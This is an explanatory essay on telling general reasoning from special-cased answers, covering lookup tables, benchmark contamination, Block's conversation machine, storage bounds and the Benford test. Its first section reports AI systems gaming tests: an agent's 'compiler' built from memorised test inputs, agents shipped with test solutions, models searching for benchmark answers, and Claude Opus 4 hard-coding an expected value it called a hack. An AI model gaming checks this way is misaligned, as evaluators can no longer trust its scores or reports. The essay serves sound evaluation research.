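# Telling reasoning from special-cased answers when a test's correct outputs are known in advance

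## What it means to special-case a test of reasoning

Special-casing a test means getting its items right through advance preparation for those particular items rather than through a general method. A pupil who memorises the answer key special-cases a test, as does a program that recognises the questions. This possibility matters whenever people treat a test score as evidence of reasoning, especially when the correct answers exist before the test begins.

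A function that decides whether a number is prime is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the test consists of the five numbers 2, 9, 17, 21 and 29. A correct function returns true for 2, 17 and 29, and false for 9 and 21. Both of these functions pass:

```python
# by division
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
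    return True

# from a list
def is_prime(n):
    answers = {2: True, 9: False, 17: True, 21: False, 29: True}
    return answers.get(n, False)
```

The dividing function tries every whole number from 2 up to n − 1 and returns false as soon as one divides n exactly. The list function looks n up among five stored answers and returns false if n is not there. The two functions give identical outputs on the test, but for a sixth number, 37, which is prime, the dividing function returns true and the list function returns false.

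A sixth number helps the tester tell the two functions apart only if they return different answers for it. If the tester had picked 39, both would have correctly returned false. Only 168 of the numbers below 1,000 are prime, so a function that returns false for every number it hasn't stored is right about 83% of the time on those numbers.

The list function is a *lookup table*, a stored list of inputs with their outputs, which the program consults instead of computing. A *targeted patch* is a change that repairs behaviour on the tested cases and leaves the underlying method as it was. Take the bad rule that 2 and all odd numbers are prime. It fails on 9 and 21. Add one line that returns false for those two numbers and the function passes all five items, while it still reports 15 as prime. The dividing function, by contrast, earns a *natural pass*: it passes as a consequence of a general method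 that nobody supplied with the test's answers. (The word "natural" comes from a 2015 paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences.)

Usage of "special-casing" varies. In its 2025 system card for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the AI company Anthropic uses "hard-coding" for solutions that directly output the expected values and "special-casing" for solutions that are not general enough. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses the narrower label "input special-casing" for chains of "if" statements keyed on the exact inputs the tests use. It recommends probing for this by changing such an input slightly, as swapping 29 for 37 does. Special-casing in the broad sense covers all of these.

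*Visible tests* are those that a system or its builder can see while working towards a pass. *Held-out tests* cover the same task, but the tester keeps them from both until scoring. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks built around this division. For a database, the visible tests try each kind of query operation separately, and the held-out tests combine several in one query. The written specification already requires every such combination. If it didn't, a low held-out score might show only that the tester had added new requirements.

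The difference between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any positive gap as gaming, because a programmer who builds each feature honestly but gets how the features interact wrong will also produce a gap.

### Four routes to an unearned pass

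A test can be special-cased without anyone intending to deceive. A designer can write the correct answers into the system, a model can memorise them in training, a shortcut can happen to produce them, or someone can patch the failures one by one.

Designers have supplied answers to their agents both on purpose and, by their own account, by mistake. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark on which AI agents carry out tasks at a computer's command line, and its *Leaderboard integrity update* lists several cases. The company OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program file, and apologised publicly after the benchmark's team removed its entry. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded the folder of tests for each task along with its agent. It said this happened by accident when it moved code from one setup to another. Even if it was an accident, the agent had access to the tests,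 so its score was no longer evidence that it had managed without them.

A model can memorise a test's answers in training without anyone intending it. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close equivalents, in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a widely used test of repairing bugs in real software. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the human-written reference fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word. The test's problems come from public code, which many developers train on. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith.

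How much contamination helps a model depends on what the model saw. *DCR* (2025) distinguishes exposure to test inputs alone, such as the question "Is 29 prime?", from exposure to inputs with their answers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, add exposure to the type of task. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by familiarity. This kind of exposure is hard to separate from ordinary learning, since people also acquire general methods by practising on similar problems.

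*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) counts a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. If the wording differs, the training item is a *semantic duplicate*. Developers who screen their data usually search for matching wording. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search for runs of eight matching tokens (words or pieces of words) between training documents and benchmark items. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents had matches. This low figure suggests that little text was copied, but a thoroughly reworded question contains no such run, so the search doesn't show whether the data contains semantic duplicates.

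A shortcut is a simple rule that agrees with the correct method on the items the tester happened to choose. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were, so a habit of answering "prime" would score well even though nobody had leaked the answers. The March version scored 97.6% and the June version 2.4%, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the paper, reports a second trial with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version had almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", and neither was usually testing for divisors. In one March response, the model listed the divisors it would need to check, asserted that none of them worked, and gave the correct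 answer without writing out any division.

Patches arise when whoever is working on a program can see which test items fail. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 was adding size calculations to a piece of software. It derived most of them properly but got stuck on a test that expected the value 10 for one blank input. After repeated failures, it wrote a branch that returns 10 for that input, commented "This is clearly a hack", and eventually submitted the code with that branch. The model did not hide the hack, but passing the test is still no evidence that the calculation is correct. The same thing can happen slowly to a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* points out that when many groups work for years to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that suit it, even if no group ever trained on its items.

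### Performance and competence

*Performance* is the score a system gets, and *competence* is the general ability people take the score to show. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction between knowing a language and using it. In cognitive science, according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), competence usually means the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance means the observable behaviour of a system exercising that capacity. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to differences between people and machines in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

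According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a capacity is present. A child who understands that other people can hold false beliefs may fail a test of that understanding because she did not follow the wording of the question. The GPT-4 comparison contains a similar error. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that would run as submitted fell from 52% to 10% between March and June. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. The measure did not test whether the code inside the marks was correct.

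Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to make competence testable by defining it over a family of problems instead of a fixed set. They require a model to be right on every instance that the same rule governs, at every size and under every rewording that preserves the answer. In their task, a model reads shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and must say whether one named person is in front of another. With 1,024 names, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both the original and an equivalent rewording right in only 56.8% of pairs.

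A single wrong answer breaks the condition, while a finite run of right answers supports it only over the range tested, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge. The condition is also stricter than Chomsky's idea. On his account, a speaker who gets lost in a very long sentence still knows the grammar, and a person who makes a mistake while ordering a thousand names may still know what "in front of" implies. A failure at that length therefore refutes reliable application of the rule without showing that the rule is missing. Reading the code would show whether the rule is missing from the list version of `is_prime`, but no score could show this.

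### Calibration, consistency and inductive generalisation

Every number is either prime or not. Three broader properties that people test for in reasoners are easier to fake, because each is a relation among many answers.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The easiest way to pass a calibration test without reasoning is to state the known base rate every time. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster can pass by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky.

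*Consistency* is agreement among a system's own answers, for example that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to 1. The simplest way to pass a consistency test without reasoning is to answer from one arbitrary but complete story, giving probability 1 to everything in the story and 0 to everything else, even if the story is false. Fixed answering habits can also produce some consistency. In the ordering experiments, the small model Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both wordings in 75.3% of pairs with eight names. Once Jiang and Zhai corrected for the model's bias towards one answer, its agreement across all sizes averaged no better than chance.

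*Inductive generalisation* is finding a rule from examples that also holds for cases not shown. The easiest way to pass a test of it without finding a rule is to store the examples. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead returned a list of the eastbound trains they had seen. A checker that only compares labels accepts this list, but if the trains are renamed, the list fails while a real rule still works.

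A model can also both store examples and find the rule. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the hidden rule better tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was moderate (0.54, compared with 0.85 for people), and some success may have come from retrieving earlier examples.

### What could tell the two programs apart

If the tester cannot rule out that the correct outputs have reached the system, a perfect score on the five numbers does not distinguish the function that divides from the function that consults a list, because both produce that score. It is also hard to make answers secret again once they are public. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using search tools to find benchmark answers during a test. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance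 by about 15%.

The useful observations are those that would distinguish the two functions even if every test answer had leaked. One is the output for 37. Another is the amount of work each function does on the original five numbers. The dividing function needs two divisions to reject 9 and 27 divisions to accept 29, while the list function does a single lookup for each.

Researchers have looked for such differences in several ways. Some use arguments and proofs to establish what tests a program can pass without the relevant knowledge. Others experiment with coding agents, or plant test questions in training data, to measure how often unearned passes occur and how much they add to a score. Researchers also use new or altered tests, whose items differ from the stored ones, and unsolved problems, which have no answer key. Finally, they can examine code, written reasoning and internal workings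 to learn how a system solved a task and not just whether it did, a distinction NIST draws for AI agents.

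## How large would a lookup table have to be?

The list version of `is_prime` fails on 37 because its author stored only five answers. A list covering every number the tester could ask about would never fail. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block based an argument on a complete list of this kind, with conversations instead of numbers.

### Block's conversation machine

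Block argued against the view that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. This view grew out of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

If the test lasts an hour, a typist can produce only finitely many sequences of sentences, so in principle they could all be listed. A very large team could then pick out every sequence in which one party's contributions all make sense. The team might keep the replies convincing by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

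The machine needs only these sequences and a way to search them. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up. It would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

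Block's claim is stronger than the claim that test scores can mislead. If he is right, even a complete record of what a system would do in every possible test would not settle whether it thinks. Held-out questions would not expose his machine, because its table has a reply to each of them. A longer test would not help in principle either, since the team could write a longer table.

The argument depends on the reader agreeing that the machine is stupid, and Block admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" of processing it lacks. He does say that the machine is unintelligent because looking up a reply is such elementary processing, not because it copies. In his view, a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, with no clever authors behind it, would be just as unintelligent.

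### Counting the entries

Block estimates the number of entries in answer to the objection that nobody could build the machine. He uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation takes perhaps 100 sentences, so the list would hold (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

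Block also describes a smaller table, which stores a single reply to each thing the judge might type, so its size depends only on the number of possible inputs from the judge. On the same figures, the table needs 10¹⁵ replies to cover the judge's first sentence, 10³⁰ to cover two and 10⁷⁵⁰ to cover fifty. Storing ten times as many replies extends the judge's side of the conversation by little more than one word.

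The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a more careful count. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly words from a list of the 10,000 commonest, and arrives at about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for one turn. Fifty turns would need more than 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ replies. (McDermott's own total, 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, is too low for his figure per turn, but nothing in his argument depends on the difference.)

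This does little to weaken Block's argument, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such an account. He also suggests that a smaller machine might do as well as most people if it combined a few stored conversations with conversational tricks. McDermott objects that such a machine would no longer be the trivial one that Block asked readers to dismiss. For example, a judge might say "My name is Pradeep" and later ask the machine to recall the name. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A program can merge these branches by saving the name in a variable, but it then keeps track of something the judge told it, and it is no longer obviously stupid.

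### Could the table be an optimised mind?

McDermott also denies that the full table must be unintelligent because it is a table. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to hold the conversation. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run, often make code faster by doing some of its work in advance. In *partial evaluation*, the compiler runs any part of the program whose inputs it already knows and stores the results. In *loop unrolling*, it writes out a repeated step as a sequence of steps. The model of Aunt Bertha can receive only finitely many inputs in an hour, so a compiler with unlimited time and storage could work out the reply to each, producing Block's table. Every step of the conversion preserves the program's replies, and McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent.

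The same procedure turns the version of `is_prime` that uses division into a list. If the tester will ask only about numbers from 0 to 99, a compiler can run the function on all 100 and store the results. The list is correct for those numbers because the function was correct, and nobody had to supply the answers.

McDermott is right that a table's form does not reveal where its answers came from, but his argument does not refute Block. Block holds that intelligence depends on the processing as well as the replies, so a conversion that keeps every reply but strips out the processing removes what is in dispute. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't settle the question either, since removing enough grains destroys a heap of sand even though no single grain makes the difference. A tester can treat the hundred-entry list as good evidence about the function that generated it, but not as evidence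 that the list itself can handle 101.

### Why no physical machine could hold the table

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) grants that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how a judge could rule it out in practice. He models the test on *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier asks a prover random questions and accepts a small, known chance of error.

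In one such proof, the prover claims that two large networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one at random, scrambles the labels on its nodes and asks the prover which network it was. If the two differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test and does not claim the test is formally such a proof.

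Random questions also tell the judge about questions that nobody asked. Shieber credits a system with a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of questions, whether or not anyone ever puts them to it. Suppose the judge draws k sequences at random and the system handles more than 75% of them sensibly. The chance that a system without the general capacity would do so well is less than e^(−k/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. (The bound is loose: for 100 sequences the true chance is below one in a million.)

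Storage matters because a good score on random questions is evidence that the system can handle half of all possible questions, not just the ones the judge asks. A table of replies to the judge's questions grows only in proportion to their length and would fit on any laptop, but a table covering half of all possible questions grows exponentially with their length.

Shieber then calculates how long a conversation the table could cover if the whole universe were its memory. He divides the universe into the smallest volumes that could physically hold a bit, counts one bit for each, and rounds up generously to 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Since 10²⁰⁰ is roughly 2⁶⁷⁰, the table could cover about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the estimate of the universe's capacity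 were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table could still cover only about four minutes of conversation.

A later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014), puts the limit at 37 seconds. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. A memory the size of the universe also could not deliver its replies in time, because no signal travels faster than light, and allowing for this lowers the limit to 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit (10¹² bits) in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

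These figures undermine Block's argument only if the test is meant for machines that could exist. The philosopher Pruss (2024) suggests adding that restriction to the test by limiting the machine's memory to within a factor of ten of a person's. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and he leaves open that another argument might show that the Turing test is insufficient. A machine too small to hold the table could still run on shallow rules.

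### Fifty questions, fixed or random

Most tests of reasoning draw on far fewer possible questions than an open conversation does, but the sampling argument still applies. Suppose a table holds the right answers to 90% of a large pool of questions and gets the rest wrong. If the tester draws 50 questions at random, the table passes all of them with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the tester instead uses the same 50 questions every time and the builder knows them, a table of just those 50 answers is certain to pass, however little of the pool it covers. The "compiler" made of memorised test inputs relied on this.

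The more of the question pool a lookup table covers, the weaker a perfect score on 50 random questions is as evidence against it. A table that covers 99% of the pool passes with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, and the tester needs about 300 questions to reduce this to 5%.

The calculation assumes that the tester chooses questions at random and keeps them secret until the system has to answer. Shieber describes how a "cooked demo" breaks these conditions. The questioner keeps to a line of conversation that the program handles well, and the transcript looks as impressive to an onlooker as an honest one. A published record of perfect answers therefore convinces only people who have reason to trust how the tester picked the questions.

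The pool must also be too large for the system to store. Drawing 50 questions at random from a benchmark of 500 doesn't help if all 500 have leaked. For `is_prime`, a table of one-bit answers for every ten-digit number would take up nine billion bits, or about a gigabyte, which fits on a phone. A table for every hundred-digit number would take up about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, which no device could hold.

Finally, the system must work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other. The judges have a sensible conversation with each other, and the program contributes nothing to it. The program needs no table, so a limit on its memory would not rule it out.

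Even when all these conditions hold, a shortcut can pass. Only about one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime, so a program that always returns false has about an 80% chance of being right on all of 50 randomly chosen ones. The tester can prevent this by making half the numbers prime, but only if they think of the shortcut first.

### Growth with the length of the question

Storage capacity changes with technology, so some writers look at how fast the resources a program needs grow as the questions get longer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, stresses the gap between polynomial and exponential growth. Under polynomial growth, doubling the length of a question multiplies the resources needed by a roughly fixed factor, while under exponential growth every added character does so. Each extra digit makes a complete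 list of primality answers ten times longer, while the code of the dividing function stays the same.

Aaronson draws a limited conclusion from this gap. A table of all conversations up to a given length would be enormous but finite, so a computer could in principle pass the Turing test. Anyone who says that no computer ever could must therefore argue about the resources it would need. Other writers make the stronger claim that a *compact* program that passed would have to contain abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain its small size. Aaronson finds this view "extremely interesting" but declines to say whether the rate of growth separates minds from tables. He is more willing to apply the idea to knowledge, and suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having a method that can answer a large and perhaps unlimited set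 of questions in a reasonable time.

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021), a reply to Aaronson, argues that a lookup table shows only that enough memory can replace almost all computing, and expresses doubt that this matters to the philosophy of mind. It matters for testing, though, because a tester can often find out how much memory a system has.

The criterion also depends on which resource the tester measures. The dividing function has very little code, but to accept a prime of d digits it tries nearly every smaller number as a divisor, so its running time grows exponentially with d. A ban on all exponential growth would therefore rule out this general method along with the list. Block raises the possibility that human thinking also relies on methods whose resource use would grow exponentially on long enough problems, in which case people would count as unintelligent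 under a strict ban. Shieber avoids this by restricting only storage, on the ground that memorising every answer requires exponential storage. A system that answers a vast range of questions from a small memory must work out at least some of its answers, though not necessarily correctly.

### Testing for structure without an answer key

For one simple class of functions, computer scientists have proved exactly how much a tester can learn from a few random questions. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a way to test whether a program's answers follow a linear rule without knowing any of the correct answers. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls their work the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of how to check a large object by looking at small random parts of it.

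The program takes a string of n bits (0s and 1s) and returns one bit. Strings add position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y. Every linear function returns 1 if the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. For each check, the tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and sees whether the first two outputs add up to the third.

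According to a theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a function that passes a random check with probability at least 1 − ε agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction ε of strings. So if a program differs from every linear function on more than 10% of strings, each check has more than a 10% chance of catching it. The chance that it survives 50 checks is at most about 0.5%, the same as for the table that covered 90% of its pool. *High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing* (2013) points out that the number of checks depends on how sure the tester wants to be, not on the length of the strings. For strings of 1,000 bits, a full table would need about 10³⁰¹ entries, but 50 checks take only 150 questions.

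Passing the test is evidence that the program computes a linear function on almost all strings, but not that it computes the right one. A function that returns 0 for every string always passes, because 0 + 0 = 0. If the right answer is the sum of the first and third bits, this function is wrong on half of all strings, and no number of linearity checks will show it. To test for correctness, the tester needs a few known answers. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each random question with a known answer has an even chance of exposing the wrong one.

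Linear structure also lets the tester avoid relying on the answer stored for a given input x. If f agrees with a linear function almost everywhere, then f(x + r) + f(r), for a random string r, almost always equals the linear function's value at x. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls this *self-correction* because it recovers right answers from a program that is mostly right.

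It can also uncover special-casing. Suppose a program returns 0 for every 1,000-bit string except 50 published test questions, for which it has stored the right answers. It passes the published test and will almost certainly pass the linearity test too, since randomly chosen strings are very unlikely to be among the 50. But if the tester takes a published question x whose stored answer is 1 and asks about x + r and r instead, where r is a random string, the program will almost certainly return 0 for both. Their sum is 0, which contradicts the stored answer. The method works because linearity relates the answer to each question to the answers to random other questions, and few subjects outside mathematics have an equation that does this.

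## The Benford test: a mathematical question with a known best answer

A lookup table needs only one entry if the best answer to every question is the same number, however many questions the tester has. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) describes a test with infinitely many questions that a program can pass by returning one stored number.

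### Probabilities for statements that are already true or false

The test comes from the study of *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of someone who has all the information needed to answer a question but has not had time to work out the answer. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π is fixed, and a computer can calculate it, but a person who has to bet before running the calculation should put the chance that it is a 7 at about 10%.

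Ordinary probability theory does not allow this bet, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the digit. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement follows from anything. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and could be that sure only after doing the calculation.

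The 2015 paper starts from a time limit instead. It numbers all the sentences in the language of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can express almost everything they prove. A program M receives the number N of a sentence and must return M(N), the probability that the sentence is true, within a time that depends on N. With unlimited time, M could search for a proof or disproof and then answer 1 or 0, but the limit often forces it to answer before it can find one.

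### A test that one stored number can pass

The questions use *arrow notation*, a way of writing extremely large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. With n for the number of arrows, the rules are:

- 3↑¹k = 3ᵏ
- 3↑ⁿ1 = 3
- 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1))

So 3↑¹3 is 27, and 3↑²3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3↑³3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know its first digit.

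All these numbers are powers of 3, whose first digits are known to follow *Benford's law*, as do those of numbers from many other sources. Under this law, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1 this is log₁₀(2), or about 0.30103, which is higher than the one in nine that a person might guess. Six of the first 20 powers of 3, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, begin with 1: 19,683, 177,147, 1,594,323, 14,348,907, 129,140,163 and 1,162,261,467. As more powers of 3 are included, the proportion that begin with 1 provably tends to log₁₀(2).

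In the *Benford test*, M assigns a probability to each sentence "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". M passes if its probabilities tend to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The time limit can grow about as fast as 3↑ᵏN, as long as k is fixed in advance. But n has no upper bound, so for large enough n, 3↑ⁿ3 is far too large for M to write out in time.

This program passes:

```python
def probability(sentence):
    # "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1"
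    if is_benford_sentence(sentence):
        return log10(2)
    return 0.5
```

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it is "easy to pass the Benford test by hard-coding in the probability" but "more difficult to pass the Benford test in a natural way".

### Irreducible patterns

To make the harder task precise, they first ask why log₁₀(2) is the best answer. It is the best answer for 3↑ⁿ3 only if no comparably quick calculation does better on any of the sentences. The frequency of leading 1s is not enough, because ordinary powers of 3 begin with 1 just as often, yet a reasoner who gives a probability of 0.301 that 3¹⁰⁰ begins with 1 has missed an easy calculation. The logarithm of 3¹⁰⁰ is about 47.712, so the number begins with the digits of 10^0.712, about 5.15.

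An *irreducible pattern* is a set of sentences for which this holds. Let S be an infinite set of sentence numbers. ZFC must prove or disprove every sentence in S, and some program must be able to recognise the members of S within a time limit T(N). Now let W be any program that selects some of the sentences in S, again within time T(N). Then S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is one constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards,

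|r(m, W) − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

Here r(m, W) is the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that W selects, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. The condition applies only where W selects at least m sentences. The left side is the gap between r(m, W) and p, and the right side is the largest gap the definition allows.

The tolerance is modeled on how the results of a biased coin vary. In m flips, the fraction of heads typically differs from the true probability by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Over an endless run of flips, some differences will exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√m, and the factor √(log log m) allows for them. The factor k(W) is needed because some of the many possible selection programs will pick out a lopsided set by luck. There are more long programs than short ones, so long programs get more leeway. The constant c allows for fluctuations near the start.

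If c · k(W) were 1, the permitted gap would be about 0.015 after 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 after a million. A program whose selected sentences continued to be true 35% of the time would therefore eventually violate the inequality for p = 0.301.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a biased coin decided which sentences in S were provable, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1, so the definition is no stricter than randomness. They assume, but do not prove, that the Benford sentences form such a pattern, so the "known" best answer rests on a conjecture. If someone found a quick way to predict the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3, a better reasoner would use it and fail the Benford test.

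The *generalised Benford test* requires that, for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, M(N) tends to p as N runs through S.

### Why a list of stored probabilities fails

The program with one stored number fails the generalised test on the sequence "0 = 0", "not not 0 = 0", and so on, where each sentence adds another pair of "not". Every sentence in the sequence is provable, so the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, but the program returns 0.5 for each sentence.

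Storing more numbers does not solve the problem. Each j = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a sequence of sentences "3↑ⁿ3 begins with the digits of j". By Benford's law the probability for each j is log₁₀(1 + 1/j), which is about 0.176 for j = 2 and 0.0138 for j = 31, and is different for every j. If these sequences are irreducible patterns too, the generalised test requires infinitely many different limits, and a program that always returns one of 100 stored numbers can reach at most 100 of them.

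A designer could replace the list with the formula log₁₀(1 + 1/j), which covers every j. This is a larger targeted patch, and it still fails on the sequence that begins with "0 = 0".

Passing the generalised test shows that a program can handle patterns in general, but not how it got its answer to the original question. Suppose a designer takes a program that passes by a general method and adds a line that returns log₁₀(2) for the Benford sentences. If the conjecture about those sentences is right, the patched program also passes, because log₁₀(2) is the limit the general method would have reached. A preference for short programs hardly helps, since the patch is one line long.

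### Finding the number by counting

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that passes the generalised test and does not contain the value log₁₀(2). To assign a probability to sentence N, it tries the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It evaluates each candidate P using two small programs, X and Y. Each program is shorter than log N bits and defines a set of sentences that includes sentence N.

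X proposes a group for comparison, such as all the Benford sentences. Y tries to undermine the candidate by narrowing the group. The algorithm goes through the sentences that belong to both groups, in order, and checks which of them ZFC proves or disproves within time T(N). Let Q be the number it settles and F the fraction of these that are provable. The score is

B = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) )

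where K is a program's length in bits. A low score is good for P. For each P and Y, the algorithm finds the X that gives the lowest score. It then takes the Y for which this lowest score is highest, and this is the score of P. Finally, it returns the P with the lowest score.

The term K(X) penalises contrived comparison groups. Without it, one could justify almost any P by choosing an X that selects a few sentences that happen to have the right frequency. The other term rearranges the inequality for irreducible patterns to compare the gap between F and P with the gap that chance would allow. It gives less weight to the gap when Y is long, because a long enough program can find a lopsided subset in any data.

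Counting stops at the first sentence that the algorithm cannot settle in time, because skipping such sentences could bias the count. For example, if true sentences tended to have short proofs and false ones long disproofs, the settled sentences would be mostly true. *Benford Test with Gaps*, a later forum post, says that every method its author knew for passing the test relied on stopping this way, and that this seemed to interfere with consistency between answers.

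The proof that the algorithm works has two halves. Suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern S with probability p.

- If P is as close to p as the candidates allow, let X be the program that recognises S. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, no Y can find a subset of S whose frequency strays far from p. The score therefore stays below some constant C, however large N becomes.
- If P is wrong by at least some fixed amount, let Y be the program that recognises S. Whatever X proposes, the algorithm then counts only sentences in S, and their frequency tends to p. The gap between F and P doesn't close, while the factor √Q keeps growing. For each X shorter than C bits, the score eventually passes C. There are only finitely many such programs, and any longer X scores at least C through the term K(X).

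For large enough N, then, every wrong candidate scores at least C, the right one scores less, and the algorithm's answers converge to p.

The running time is proportional to T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). The factor N⁴ comes from four nested loops over candidates, choices of Y, choices of X, and earlier sentences. For sentence number 1,000, these loops can require 10¹² rounds of simulation, each of which may take the full time limit.

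This is a natural pass in the sense that the algorithm gets its number by counting and would get a different number for a different pattern. However, the authors built the score from the inequality that defines the test, so they fitted the algorithm to this type of question, though not to any particular answer. The guarantee also applies only in the limit. The first two Benford numbers, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, begin with 2 and 7, so the observed frequency of a leading 1 is zero in the only two cases anyone is likely to settle.

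### Telling the algorithm which questions count

An earlier version of the test appeared in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts from 2015. It used Ackermann numbers, which also grow extremely fast. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10 and always begins with 1, so these cases were exceptions. A later post, also titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, switched to 3↑ⁿ3 so that the same answer would be reasonable every time.

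The series also defines a *weak Benford test*, in which the algorithm may use the fact that only its answers to the Benford sentences count. The algorithm predicts a string of 0s and 1s that records whether each Benford sentence is true and has a 0 in every other position, so it no longer has to pick these sentences out from the rest of mathematics.

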